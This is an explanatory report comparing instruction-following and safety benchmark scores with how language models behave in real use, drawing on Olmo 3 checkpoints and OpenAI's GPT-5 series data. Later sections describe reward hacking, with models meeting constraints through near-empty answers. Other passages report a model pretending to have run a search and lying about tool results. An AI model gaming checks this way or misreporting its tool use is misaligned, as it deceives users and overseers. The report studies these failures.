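# Do gains on instruction-following and safety benchmarks predict how language models behave with users?

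## Benchmarks, further training and what users encounter

A chat assistant is a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, trained to answer people's requests. Developers track its progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests with a rule for scoring the answers. An instruction-following benchmark measures whether answers obey the specific demands in a request, such as a word limit. A safety benchmark measures how often a model gives help that it should withhold. Developers often train a released or nearly finished model further and announce that both scores have improved. But people use the model in different circumstances from those in the benchmarks, so better scores alone don't show that users will notice a change.

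*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in detail a model that the Allen Institute for AI released after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and then kept training on the same data to 2,300 steps. Between these two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), the score on IFEval, the most widely used instruction-following benchmark, rose from 89.0 to 93.8. The score on IFBench, a harder successor, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and the average over several safety benchmarks rose from 68.8 to 83.6. But the score on AlpacaEval, where another language model (the judge model) grades replies to general requests, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. One of the safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak, includes harmless requests written in the style of an attack, and the share of these that the model answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%.

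Suppose a company runs its customer service on the earlier checkpoint and has to decide whether to switch to the later one. The changes in IFEval and AlpacaEval scores are too large to be noise, since repeated runs of one model typically vary by about 0.9 points on IFEval and 1.2 on AlpacaEval. But these changes don't by themselves show how the later checkpoint would behave with the company's customers.

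### What the benchmarks contain

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts built around 25 types of constraint. One prompt calls for a short blog post about a trip to Japan in under 300 words, and a small program counts the words in the answer and returns pass or fail. Other constraints forbid commas, fix the number of paragraphs or require a keyword to appear a certain number of times. Zhou and colleagues chose constraints that a program can check the same way every time because human graders are slow and expensive, judge models make errors, and a request for "a funny tone" has no clear standard to grade against.

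Constraint satisfaction is the share of checkable constraints that a model's answers meet. In late 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints in IFEval, but it met every constraint in only 76.9% of prompts, because missing one constraint fails the whole prompt. Even mechanical checking takes some judgement. For example, an answer that ends with the required postscript in bold type fails a plain text match. IFEval therefore has a second, looser score, for which the program removes formatting marks and opening or closing lines and checks again. Removing lines can let an overlong answer pass the word-limit check.

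The verifier doesn't check whether the post is about Japan, so a 290-word post about Norway would pass, as would a dull or muddled one. IFEval doesn't measure response quality, meaning how well an answer does what the request asked apart from its constraints, and this quality can fall during training without reducing the model's reward.

Safety benchmarks have no test as clear-cut as a word count. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, divide a safety benchmark into a set of prompts and a scorer, which consists of the judge model or program, its rubric, the scale and the threshold. If a prompt requests an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password, a flat refusal is safe and a ready-to-send email is unsafe, but an answer that explains in general terms how such emails work could be labelled either way. It would probably score 0.5 on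 the scale in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial answer and 0 for full compliance. JailbreakBench's scorer labels an answer unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, while ForbiddenQuestions' scorer labels almost any answer unsafe. This difference is one reason why Khan and Hadfield-Menell do not treat a safety score as a property of the model alone. HarmBench, one of the benchmarks behind the Olmo average, pairs 320 harmful prompts with a classifier that labels each answer. The later Olmo checkpoint scored 89.7 on it, against 73.5 for the earlier one.

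### How further reinforcement learning works

Further reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already do the task some of the time. The model produces a group of answers to each training prompt, a verifier or judge model gives each answer a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. In the Olmo run, an answer to an instruction-following prompt got a reward of 1 if it met all the constraints and 0 otherwise. For open-ended chat, a judge model gave a grade between 0 and 1. The update depends on each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing answer gets −0.25. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, so the Olmo team filtered out such groups. This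 training strengthens whatever the high-scoring answers have in common, including features that nobody meant to reward. The Olmo training prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety set, so the 15-point rise in the safety average looks like a side effect.

### What users meet

The company's customers would use the checkpoint only behind a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation, and often with tools such as web search. Filters may also stop some requests before the model receives them. This filtering alone can determine a safety score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both have perfect scores on *AIR-BENCH Live* because moderation in the API blocked every attack prompt before either model ran, so those scores describe the product and don't show how the models would have answered. Further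 training can therefore improve a model's answers to requests that a filter already blocks without any user seeing the improvement.

Tools can create failures that a plain question-and-answer benchmark cannot reveal. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They also found that the frequency of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's life than it changed between that model and its successor, although the largest swings were greater between models. Updates to the system prompt and shifts in what people ask for may both contribute to the variation during a model's life, but the data do not separate their effects. Users can therefore notice a change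 when the model has not changed, and this variation can hide a real change in the model.

The production rate measures how often a behaviour occurs in real use, per 100,000 assistant turns (replies). OpenAI's researchers estimate it by having a judge model label replies from real conversations, so it too depends on a scorer. A production rate of 50 means 50 failures per 100,000 replies of every kind, the great majority of them to requests that carry no risk. A failure rate on hard prompts covers only those prompts, so a rate of 5% means 5,000 failures per 100,000 hard prompts.

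The two are connected through the mix of requests. If each kind of request k makes up a share s(k) of all turns, and the model fails on it with probability f(k), then

production rate = 100,000 × the sum over all k of s(k) × f(k).

Suppose requests like the hard prompts make up 1% of turns and the model fails on 5% of them. That is 50 failures per 100,000 turns. If the model also fails on 0.02% of the other 99%, the total is about 70. Training that only halves the failure rate on hard prompts cuts the total to about 45, a reduction of roughly a third. If hard requests then become twice as common, the total returns to about 70 with no change in the model.

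Real figures show how loose the connection can be. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are safety evaluations built from real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues give GPT-5's results on them beside its production rates:

| Type of unsafe answer, GPT-5 | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts | Production rate per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.1% | 5.6 |
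| Harassment | 24.1% | 32.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% | 35.2 |

Sexual content and self-harm have nearly the same rate on the Challenging Prompts but differ twelvefold in actual use. Harassment has thirteen times the rate of violent wrongdoing on those prompts, yet users encountered it slightly less often. The prompts are meant to put a model under stress, so these mismatches are not a flaw in the test, but no fixed ratio converts a percentage on it into a rate in ordinary conversation.

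### Three claims about use

Someone who cites a benchmark gain as evidence about users may be making any of three claims. The weakest is about direction, that the later checkpoint will give fewer unsafe answers or meet more constraints in use than the earlier one. A claim about ranking is stronger, because it requires a list of models, perhaps from different developers with different training methods, to stand in the same order in use as on the benchmark. The strongest claim is about the rate, for instance that users will meet 20 unsafe answers per 100,000 turns where they now meet 40. A company deciding whether to switch checkpoints may need only the direction. It needs a ranking to choose among suppliers and a rate to decide how many people should review complaints.

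Exact rates would determine the ranking, and a correct ranking would determine the direction of change, but the reverse does not hold. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of unsafe answers to the Challenging Prompts on hate fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, by a factor of more than seven, while the production rate fell from 38.0 to 17.8, by a factor of about two. The benchmark had the direction right, but a forecast of a sevenfold improvement for users would have been badly wrong. Approximate rates are also of limited use, because a forecast that may be off by a factor of two cannot show whether a rate will rise or fall by a fifth.

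Two benchmarks can disagree about whether further training made a model more or less harmful, so even the direction of the change needs checking. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives the example of a Llama model that, after further training on mathematics problems, was less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent. At most one of those results can match the direction of the change that a particular group of users encounters.

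Testing theory distinguishes construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is named after, from predictive validity, the degree to which it forecasts a later outcome, here behaviour with users. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal checks of construct validity to psychological tests for traits like personality that nobody can verify directly, and lists predictive validity among the features to examine in such a check. A score can have one without the other. IFEval's word counter measures obedience to word limits about as well as anything could, but if hardly any users set a word limit, the result forecasts little that they would notice. Conversely, a safety score that mostly tracked a model's general capability would have poor construct validity, but it could still forecast misbehaviour correctly as long as more capable models also happened to misbehave less.

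### From customers' requests to fixed tests

OpenAI's first widely known work on instruction following used a test much closer to real use. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3, an earlier model, into InstructGPT in three steps. First, contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. Next, they ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to produce answers the reward model scored highly.

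In the main evaluation, contractors compared outputs on prompts from OpenAI customers who had no prompts in the training data. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. They also recorded whether each answer followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, so quality and constraint-following were judged on the same answers. Ouyang and colleagues warned that the public datasets of the time did not reflect how customers used the models. About 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing, while academic datasets favoured tasks that are easy to score, such as sorting texts into categories.

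The method had weaknesses. The contractors were not the customers, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Outsiders could not repeat the test without the customers' prompts. A public set of prompts graded by programs avoids these problems, and tests like IFEval became routine. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses IFEval as its only measure of instruction following for 18 models, which score from 73.0 to 92.2.

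A program that scores a test can also be used to assign rewards during training. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model called Tülu 3 for meeting constraints that included IFEval's own 25 types, and its IFEval score rose from 82.4 to 92.2. They also argued that most models had overfitted to those 25 types, learning the particular constraints better than the general skill. Their evidence came from IFBench, a benchmark they built from 58 new types. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 92.2 on IFEval in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, scored below 50 on IFBench.

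Ettinger and colleagues took the constraints for the Olmo run partly from IFEval's types and partly from a training set that Pyatkin and colleagues had kept separate from the IFBench test. They removed training text that overlapped with the test prompts but kept the types of constraint. The rise from 89.0 to 93.8 on IFEval therefore partly reflects training on the same types of constraint that IFEval tests. The 20-point rise on IFBench is better evidence, since the constraints in that test were new to the model. Both figures cover constraints that a program can check, not requests such as a customer's for a polite but firm reply.

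## How often benchmark changes have matched changes in real use

Williams and colleagues published both safety benchmark scores and rates measured in real use for four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). In 16 of 27 comparisons between releases, the benchmark score and the rate in real use moved in the same direction. Coin tosses would predict at least 16 of the 27 directions correctly about 22% of the time.

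### Four releases and nine kinds of content

The researchers sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the three earlier models, after identifying information had been automatically removed. They used only the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they reply. The samples covered about three months for GPT-5, four weeks for GPT-5.1, seven weeks for GPT-5.2 and two weeks for GPT-5.4. A judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

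OpenAI also had scores on its Challenging Prompts for nine of the 20 categories: extremism, hate, harassment, self-harm, graphic violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, help with violent wrongdoing and help with non-violent wrongdoing. Comparing successive releases among the four models gives three steps per category, or 27 pairs of a benchmark change and a production change in total.

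The benchmark scores for the three later models come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model. The researchers recomputed GPT-5's scores because the graders had changed since its release. In its documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI describes the prompts as multilingual and mostly drawn from conversations with several rounds, so they are closer to real use than most safety benchmarks. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 card that error rates on these hard prompts do not represent average traffic, but a change in the scores might still indicate a change in error rates in that traffic. OpenAI has a practical interest in whether it does, because the company uses these scores in its launch decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

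### How to score a prediction

Directional accuracy is the share of pairs in which the benchmark and the production rate moved in the same direction. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, unsafe answers to the prompts on hate rose from 11.7% to 15.9%, and the production rate rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 turns, so this pair counts as correct. The measure ignores the size of each change. Between the same two models, the production rate for self-harm fell only from 5.6 to 5.5, but the pair counts as a miss because the benchmark result worsened.

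To measure size, Williams and colleagues use a symmetric factor. For two rates r1 and r2 it is

max(r1/r2, r2/r1).

Help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, a change by a factor of 1.79. The researchers treat a change by a factor of at least 1.5, in either direction, as large.

A rate of zero would make the factor infinite. Jeffreys smoothing avoids this by replacing the plain rate K/N, for K events among N replies, with

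(K + 1/2) / (N + 1).

The smoothed rate is the number of events plus 0.5, divided by the number of replies plus 1. With no events in 200,000 replies, it is 0.5/200,001, or about 0.25 per 100,000. With ten events, it is about 5.25 per 100,000 instead of 5.0, so the correction matters mainly for very rare behaviour.

### Sixteen of 27

The benchmark matched the direction of change in 16 pairs, or 59%. Among the 13 pairs where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the benchmark was right in seven, or 54%, while replaying real conversations with the new model was right in 12. The cut-off makes little difference, since including graphic violence, which rose by a factor of 1.47 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, would make the benchmark right in eight of 14.

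The benchmark matched nine of the 14 smaller changes, slightly better than its record on the large ones, even though large changes should be easier to predict because chance can more easily reverse the sign of a small one.

Williams and colleagues report every row behind their totals. In a new count of those rows, made for this report, three of the misses are ties in extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer to the Challenging Prompts in that category, while the production rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. A score of zero cannot improve further, and here it also did not rise when the production rate did. Without the ties, benchmark changes matched production changes in 16 of 24 comparisons.

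The remaining pairs differ sharply by category. Hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors moved in the same direction as the benchmark at all three steps, while help with violent wrongdoing moved in the opposite direction at all three. If each change had an even chance of matching the benchmark, about one of the eight categories would match at every step and about one would match at none. Three categories matched at every step, which is only weak evidence that the benchmark works better for some kinds of content.

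The 24 pairs are not fully independent, because at two of the three steps between models the benchmark scores moved in the same direction in all eight categories. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 the scores worsened, while production rates rose in four categories. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 the scores improved, and production rates fell in five. The benchmark therefore matched nine of 16 changes at those two steps. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 the scores improved in some categories and worsened in others, and they matched seven of eight changes. But OpenAI called GPT-5.4 generally on par with GPT-5.2 on this benchmark and reported statistically significant improvements only for self-harm and non-violent wrongdoing, so most of the other matches at that step rest on score changes that may have been noise.

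### What happened when the benchmark improved

A reader of a release announcement usually sees a gain, so the ten pairs in which the benchmark improved matter most:

| Release | Category | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts | Production rate per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% → 7.7% | 23.6 → 13.2 |
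| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Harassment | 29.4% → 19.0% | 70.4 → 56.0 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% → 0.9% | 9.4 → 7.2 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Self-harm | 7.2% → 4.7% | 5.5 → 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Graphic violence | 14.5% → 9.1% | 11.3 → 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% → 2.1% | 19.7 → 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
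| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 5.0 → 3.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |

The production rate fell in seven of the ten pairs where the benchmark improved and rose in nine of the 14 where it worsened. Across all 24 pairs without ties, it fell in half, so an improvement for users was more likely when the benchmark improved (70%) than it was overall (50%).

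In all seven matching cases, the production rate fell by a smaller factor than the benchmark's failure rate. For sexual content involving minors, the rate of unsafe answers fell by a factor of almost ten on the Challenging Prompts but only 1.3 in use. We would expect this if training mostly fixes failures on requests like those in the benchmark, since other requests also contribute to the production rate. When scores get worse, the production rate does not consistently change by the smaller factor. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, harassment rose by a factor of 1.2 on the benchmark and 2.2 in use.

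### Sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing

The largest contradiction in the table is for sexual content, between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The failure rate on the benchmark fell by about 40%, but the rate in production rose by 67%. If GPT-5.2 had improved on every real request involving sexual content as much as it did on the benchmark, such requests would have had to become nearly three times as common to produce that rise.

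There is some evidence that the conversations did change. Williams and colleagues had the models write new replies to stored conversations. On conversations from GPT-5.1's period, GPT-5.1 produced disallowed sexual content at a rate of 56.2 per 100,000 and GPT-5.2 at 37.8. On conversations from its own period, GPT-5.2's rate was 100.3. So GPT-5.2 may well have been safer on the same requests, as the benchmark indicated, while users still encountered more of this content. Users may have asked for more of it, or GPT-5.2's own earlier replies in a conversation may have led to it.

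But the benchmark can also miss a real change in a model. The study doesn't cover GPT-5.2 Instant, a faster model in the same family. OpenAI reports in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that this model refused fewer requests for sexualised text than its predecessor in internal tests, and that the company added safeguards to ChatGPT in response. Yet the model's failure rate on the sexual-content benchmark fell slightly, from 8.3% to 7.3%. Prompts that earlier models failed on are useful for checking whether a developer has fixed old failures, but they may include few of the requests on which a new model fails for the first time.

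Non-violent wrongdoing from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 counts as a success for the benchmark, because the rate of unsafe answers fell both on the benchmark and in use. Unsafe answers to the Challenging Prompts fell from 7.7% to zero. In use, the rate fell by 14%, from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000, which left about 80 unsafe answers in the GPT-5.4 sample. The perfect benchmark score therefore did not mean that the problem had gone. The remaining unsafe answers may come from kinds of request that the benchmark lacks, or the judge model may have applied a stricter standard to them.

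### The same models with new scores

Seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) again reported scores on the same benchmark. GPT-5.4's figures were identical, but many figures for the two older models had changed. GPT-5.1's failure rate on non-violent wrongdoing dropped from 16.3% to 1.0%. GPT-5.2's failure rate on hate was 7.7% in the December 2025 card, 2.1% in the March 2026 card and 7.3% in the April card. OpenAI explains that scores for older models refer to their latest versions and that the evaluations vary somewhat, so it is unclear whether the models or the measurements changed.

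The benchmark matches production less often with the April scores. In the March figures, the benchmark results for hate and for sexual content involving minors worsened from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, as they did in production. In the April figures both improve, although the production rates rose by factors of 2.2 and 1.7. The April card has no scores for GPT-5. If the nine pairs from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 are therefore left unchanged, the benchmark matches the direction of 14 of the 27 production changes instead of 16, and of five of the 13 large changes instead of seven. Benchmark improvements now coincide with lower production rates in seven of 12 cases. However, the improvement on hate from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 shrinks from a factor of seven to 2.6, which is close to the factor of 2.1 in production.

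The result is thus slightly better than chance with one official set of scores and about equal to chance with the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both warn against comparing scores across cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. A buyer should therefore compare two models only within one table, and even then the difference may change in the next card.

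### From a benchmark score to a rate

Williams and colleagues also tried to turn benchmark scores into forecasts of production rates, using a log-log fit. For each category they assumed that

log q = α × log x + β,

where x is the share of unsafe answers on the Challenging Prompts, q is the production rate, and α and β are numbers to estimate from past models. If α is 1, doubling x doubles q. If α is 0.5, doubling x multiplies q by about 1.4. If α is negative, a worse benchmark score goes with a lower production rate. They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's score to get a forecast.

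Three models are too few to establish how benchmark scores relate to production rates. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so only the third model can show whether the relationship is linear. In several categories it clearly isn't. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both failed on 0.9% of the prompts about sexual content involving minors, but their production rates were 2.4 and 7.2, so no formula that uses only the score can predict both.

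With so few points, the fitted slope can have the wrong sign. On sexual content, the three earlier models were unsafe 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9% of the time on the benchmark, with production rates of 69.4, 53.0 and 88.7. Repeating the fit with these rounded numbers gives α ≈ −0.96. GPT-5.4 then did worse on the benchmark, at 6.7% unsafe, so the formula predicted that the production rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9, but it rose to 110.2. Violent wrongdoing also has a negative slope, of about −0.6.

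The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing had a different weakness. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers on the benchmark, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the forecast depended on the value that Jeffreys smoothing substituted for zero. If the benchmark had 300 prompts, that value would be 0.17%, and the fit would predict about 0.7 unsafe answers per 100,000. With 1,000 prompts, it would predict about 0.3. The published forecast was 0.7, and the actual rate was 11.4, about sixteen times the forecast.

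The simplest alternative is to ignore the benchmark and assume that the new model will have the old one's rate. The table sets both forecasts beside the result:

| Category | Forecast from benchmark | GPT-5.2's rate, unchanged | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 18.6 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
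| Graphic violence | 12.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Assuming no change in the rate gave the closer forecast in five of the nine categories. The median error was a factor of 1.4 for that forecast and 1.9 for the one based on the benchmark. The benchmark forecasts were even less accurate before the researchers corrected a mistake in their calculation, which they found after seeing the results. Data from more releases might yield a usable formula if the benchmark and its scorer stayed the same, but that is doubtful given the revisions between cards.

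### Other comparisons from OpenAI

The GPT-5.4 card also reports tests in which another model plays a troubled user over a long conversation. On emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage a harmful dependence on the assistant, the share of unsafe messages fell from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 to 1.5% for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the same behaviour in real use rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. On mental health, meaning replies that reinforce delusional or manic beliefs, the unsafe share fell from 2.5% to 1.5% in the test, but the rate in real use rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000. Only self-harm improved in both. The simulated users are deliberately adversarial and the test grades every message they receive, whereas Williams and colleagues labelled only the final replies in ordinary conversations. In these cases, a longer and more lifelike test did not better predict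 what users would encounter.

Some benchmark results have also worsened while behavior in real use improved. Before releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI ran it on part of ChatGPT's traffic and found deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned, in 1.6% of cases, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. On a set of prompts that had previously led to deception, the rate also fell, from 11.8% to 5.4%. But on a test with questions about images the model never received, the share of invented answers rose from 34.3% to 88.8% when the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer. With looser format rules, it rose from 34.1% to 54%. Deception on impossible coding tasks also rose, from 17.6% to 25.6%.

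OpenAI traced part of the image result to a conflict between following the requested format and saying that the image is missing. A model told to "only output an integer" cannot do both, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the format. Following instructions more closely can therefore worsen a model's honesty score even while its overall rate of deception in traffic falls, presumably because few users ask for an integer about a missing image.

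In a more recent and still unresolved case, an updated GPT-5.6 did significantly worse than its predecessor on the simulated-user test for self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies during online experiments (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate. The online result may be correct, but online experiments are a weak check on rare behaviour. At the rates in the GPT-5 study, a million turns would contain about 50 unsafe answers on self-harm, so chance could easily hide a 25% increase.

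### The limits of the record

All these comparisons come from one developer, which wrote the benchmarks, chose the judge models and holds the conversation data. The GPT-5 study also leaves out much of OpenAI's traffic: business accounts, conversations with file attachments and everything sent through the API, which lets other companies build on the models. The sample therefore has no conversations from, for example, customer service systems that companies have built this way.

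In rare categories, the production rates are based on few replies. GPT-5.4's self-harm rate of 3.7 corresponds to about 26 replies, and the samples for the earlier models were smaller. If the GPT-5.2 sample held one reply per conversation, its rate of 5.0 would be based on about ten replies, a count that typically varies by about three through chance. The drop from 5.5 to 5.0 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 counts as a correct prediction, but the true rate may not have changed. Some of the benchmark's correct and incorrect predictions are therefore due to sampling chance, and its true accuracy could be noticeably higher or lower than 59%.

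The 27 pairs also don't isolate the effect of further reinforcement learning. A new release can bring new training data, new tools and a new system prompt at once, and users may change what they ask for in the meantime. The two Olmo checkpoints differ only in how long the same training run continued. With fewer other changes, benchmark and production results might agree more often, or the differences might be so small that their direction is harder to predict, and we can't tell which from the GPT-5 data.

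The study also has no instruction-following benchmark, and none of its 20 behaviours is a failure to respect a word limit or a required format. It therefore doesn't measure how often a higher score on IFEval or IFBench has meant that models followed users' instructions more closely.

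## Checking that a better instruction-following score still means a useful answer

A reader without production data on instruction following can still examine the answers behind a gain on IFEval or IFBench. These benchmarks measure only constraint satisfaction, and in several experiments from 2025 and 2026, further training raised constraint satisfaction while response quality fell.

### How a verifier becomes a reward

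Take a request to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The explanation is the task, and the limit on repetition is a constraint that a program can check. For each of a request's n constraints, the verifier returns v = 1 if the answer meets it and v = 0 if not. The usual reward, as Yoon, Seo and colleagues define it in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), is the mean of these results:

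reward = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n.

An answer that meets two of three constraints gets 0.67, but would get 0 under the Olmo run's all-or-nothing rule. Under both rules, the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer does the task, so a clear explanation of the code and a single meaningless word get the same reward if both meet the constraints.

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. If x is the task, c the constraints and y an answer, then

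log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x).

The left side measures how probable the answer is given the full request. On the right, log p(c | x) is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. The reward uses the verifier's results as a proxy for log p(c | x, y), which is high when the answer meets the constraints, but it has no proxy for log p(y | x), which is high when the text would be a likely answer to the task without the constraints.

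Because of this gap, reinforcement learning can push a model towards empty answers. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a request with one hard constraint, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Six answers do the task properly, but only two of those meet the constraint. The remaining two answers are one word each, and both meet it. The average reward is 0.5, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +0.5 and each failing answer gets −0.5. On average, the proper answers get about −0.17 and the one-word answers get +0.5, so the update makes one-word answers more probable. This pressure increases when the constraint is harder for a proper answer to meet. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model earns reward without doing what the designers wanted.

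A program that ignores the prompt can still score points on IFEval. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) tested a dummy model that always outputs "AAA". It scored 17.55, mainly by meeting constraints on length, letter frequency and keywords. GPT-2, an early language model, scored slightly higher, at 19.72.

### Answers that pass without answering

Pyatkin and colleagues built the 300 prompts in IFBench by adding one or two constraints to requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. One constraint requires the answer to contain an exact count of numbers. Yoon and colleagues gave such a request to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with and without the constraint. Without it, the model wrote a substantial explanation, which three judge models rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. With the constraint, which asked for exactly five numbers, its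 whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The verifier passed this answer, but the judges rated it 2.00.

Yoon and colleagues also found that frontier models with higher constraint satisfaction on IFBench tended to give lower-quality responses. The judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated quality on the task alone, ignoring the constraint. Weak general ability doesn't explain the result, because every model they tested both with and without constraints answered well without them. Adding constraints reduced quality most in the models with the highest constraint satisfaction. This matters to buyers because Artificial Analysis, a widely used independent tester, bases its instruction-following rating only on IFBench's constraint satisfaction.

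The evidence from frontier models is correlational, because the models differ in size, data and training method, and outsiders cannot vary one of these while holding the others fixed. Some loss of quality is also unavoidable when a constraint conflicts with the task, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. They checked the IFBench prompts by hand to remove those where a model could satisfy only the task or only the constraint, but some prompts may still contain a milder conflict. The DeepSeek case involved hardly any conflict, since a good explanation can easily contain five numbers.

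### What training does to response quality

Yoon and colleagues compared three released Olmo checkpoints from just before reinforcement learning with the corresponding checkpoints from after it. In all three pairs, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose and response quality fell. But the reinforcement learning stage also trained other skills, so the constraint verifiers may not be the only cause.

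Yoon and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in five settings: two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and one version of Tülu 3. The training set had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, and the reward came only from verifiers. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93. But average response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, and it fell in every setting.

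The trained model sometimes met a prompt's constraint by leaving out the content requested. One prompt was a request for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads as a list, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, the model defined all four but omitted the marks, so it failed the check but got 5 for quality. After training, it wrote only the four words with "!?!?" before each, which passed the check but got 1. When asked to explain some code without repeating any word more than five times, the trained model answered only "config".

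Where training turned a failed check into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. It also fell by 1.26 points where the model had already passed before training, so meeting more constraints doesn't fully explain the loss. For constraints on individual words, which the models failed most often before training, constraint satisfaction rose most, quality fell most and answers became much shorter, as we would expect from the example of eight answers.

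The models also became less useful by broader measures. Yoon and colleagues tested the five settings on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which grade answers on content as well as form. Training on verifiers alone improved 14 of 45 results, nine of them in the two settings with written reasoning. ComplexBench scores format separately from utility, meaning whether the answer is useful and factual. The format score rose in four of the five settings, and the utility score fell in all five.

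In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a different model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They trained it on IFTrain, the 29 constraint types that Pyatkin and colleagues made for training. After 180 steps, the IFBench score had risen from 27.0 to 43.0, while the AdvancedIF score had fallen from 39.2 to 37.4. On prompts held back from training, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and then to 18 by step 390. When one prompt called for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times, the model answered "China" and received the full reward.

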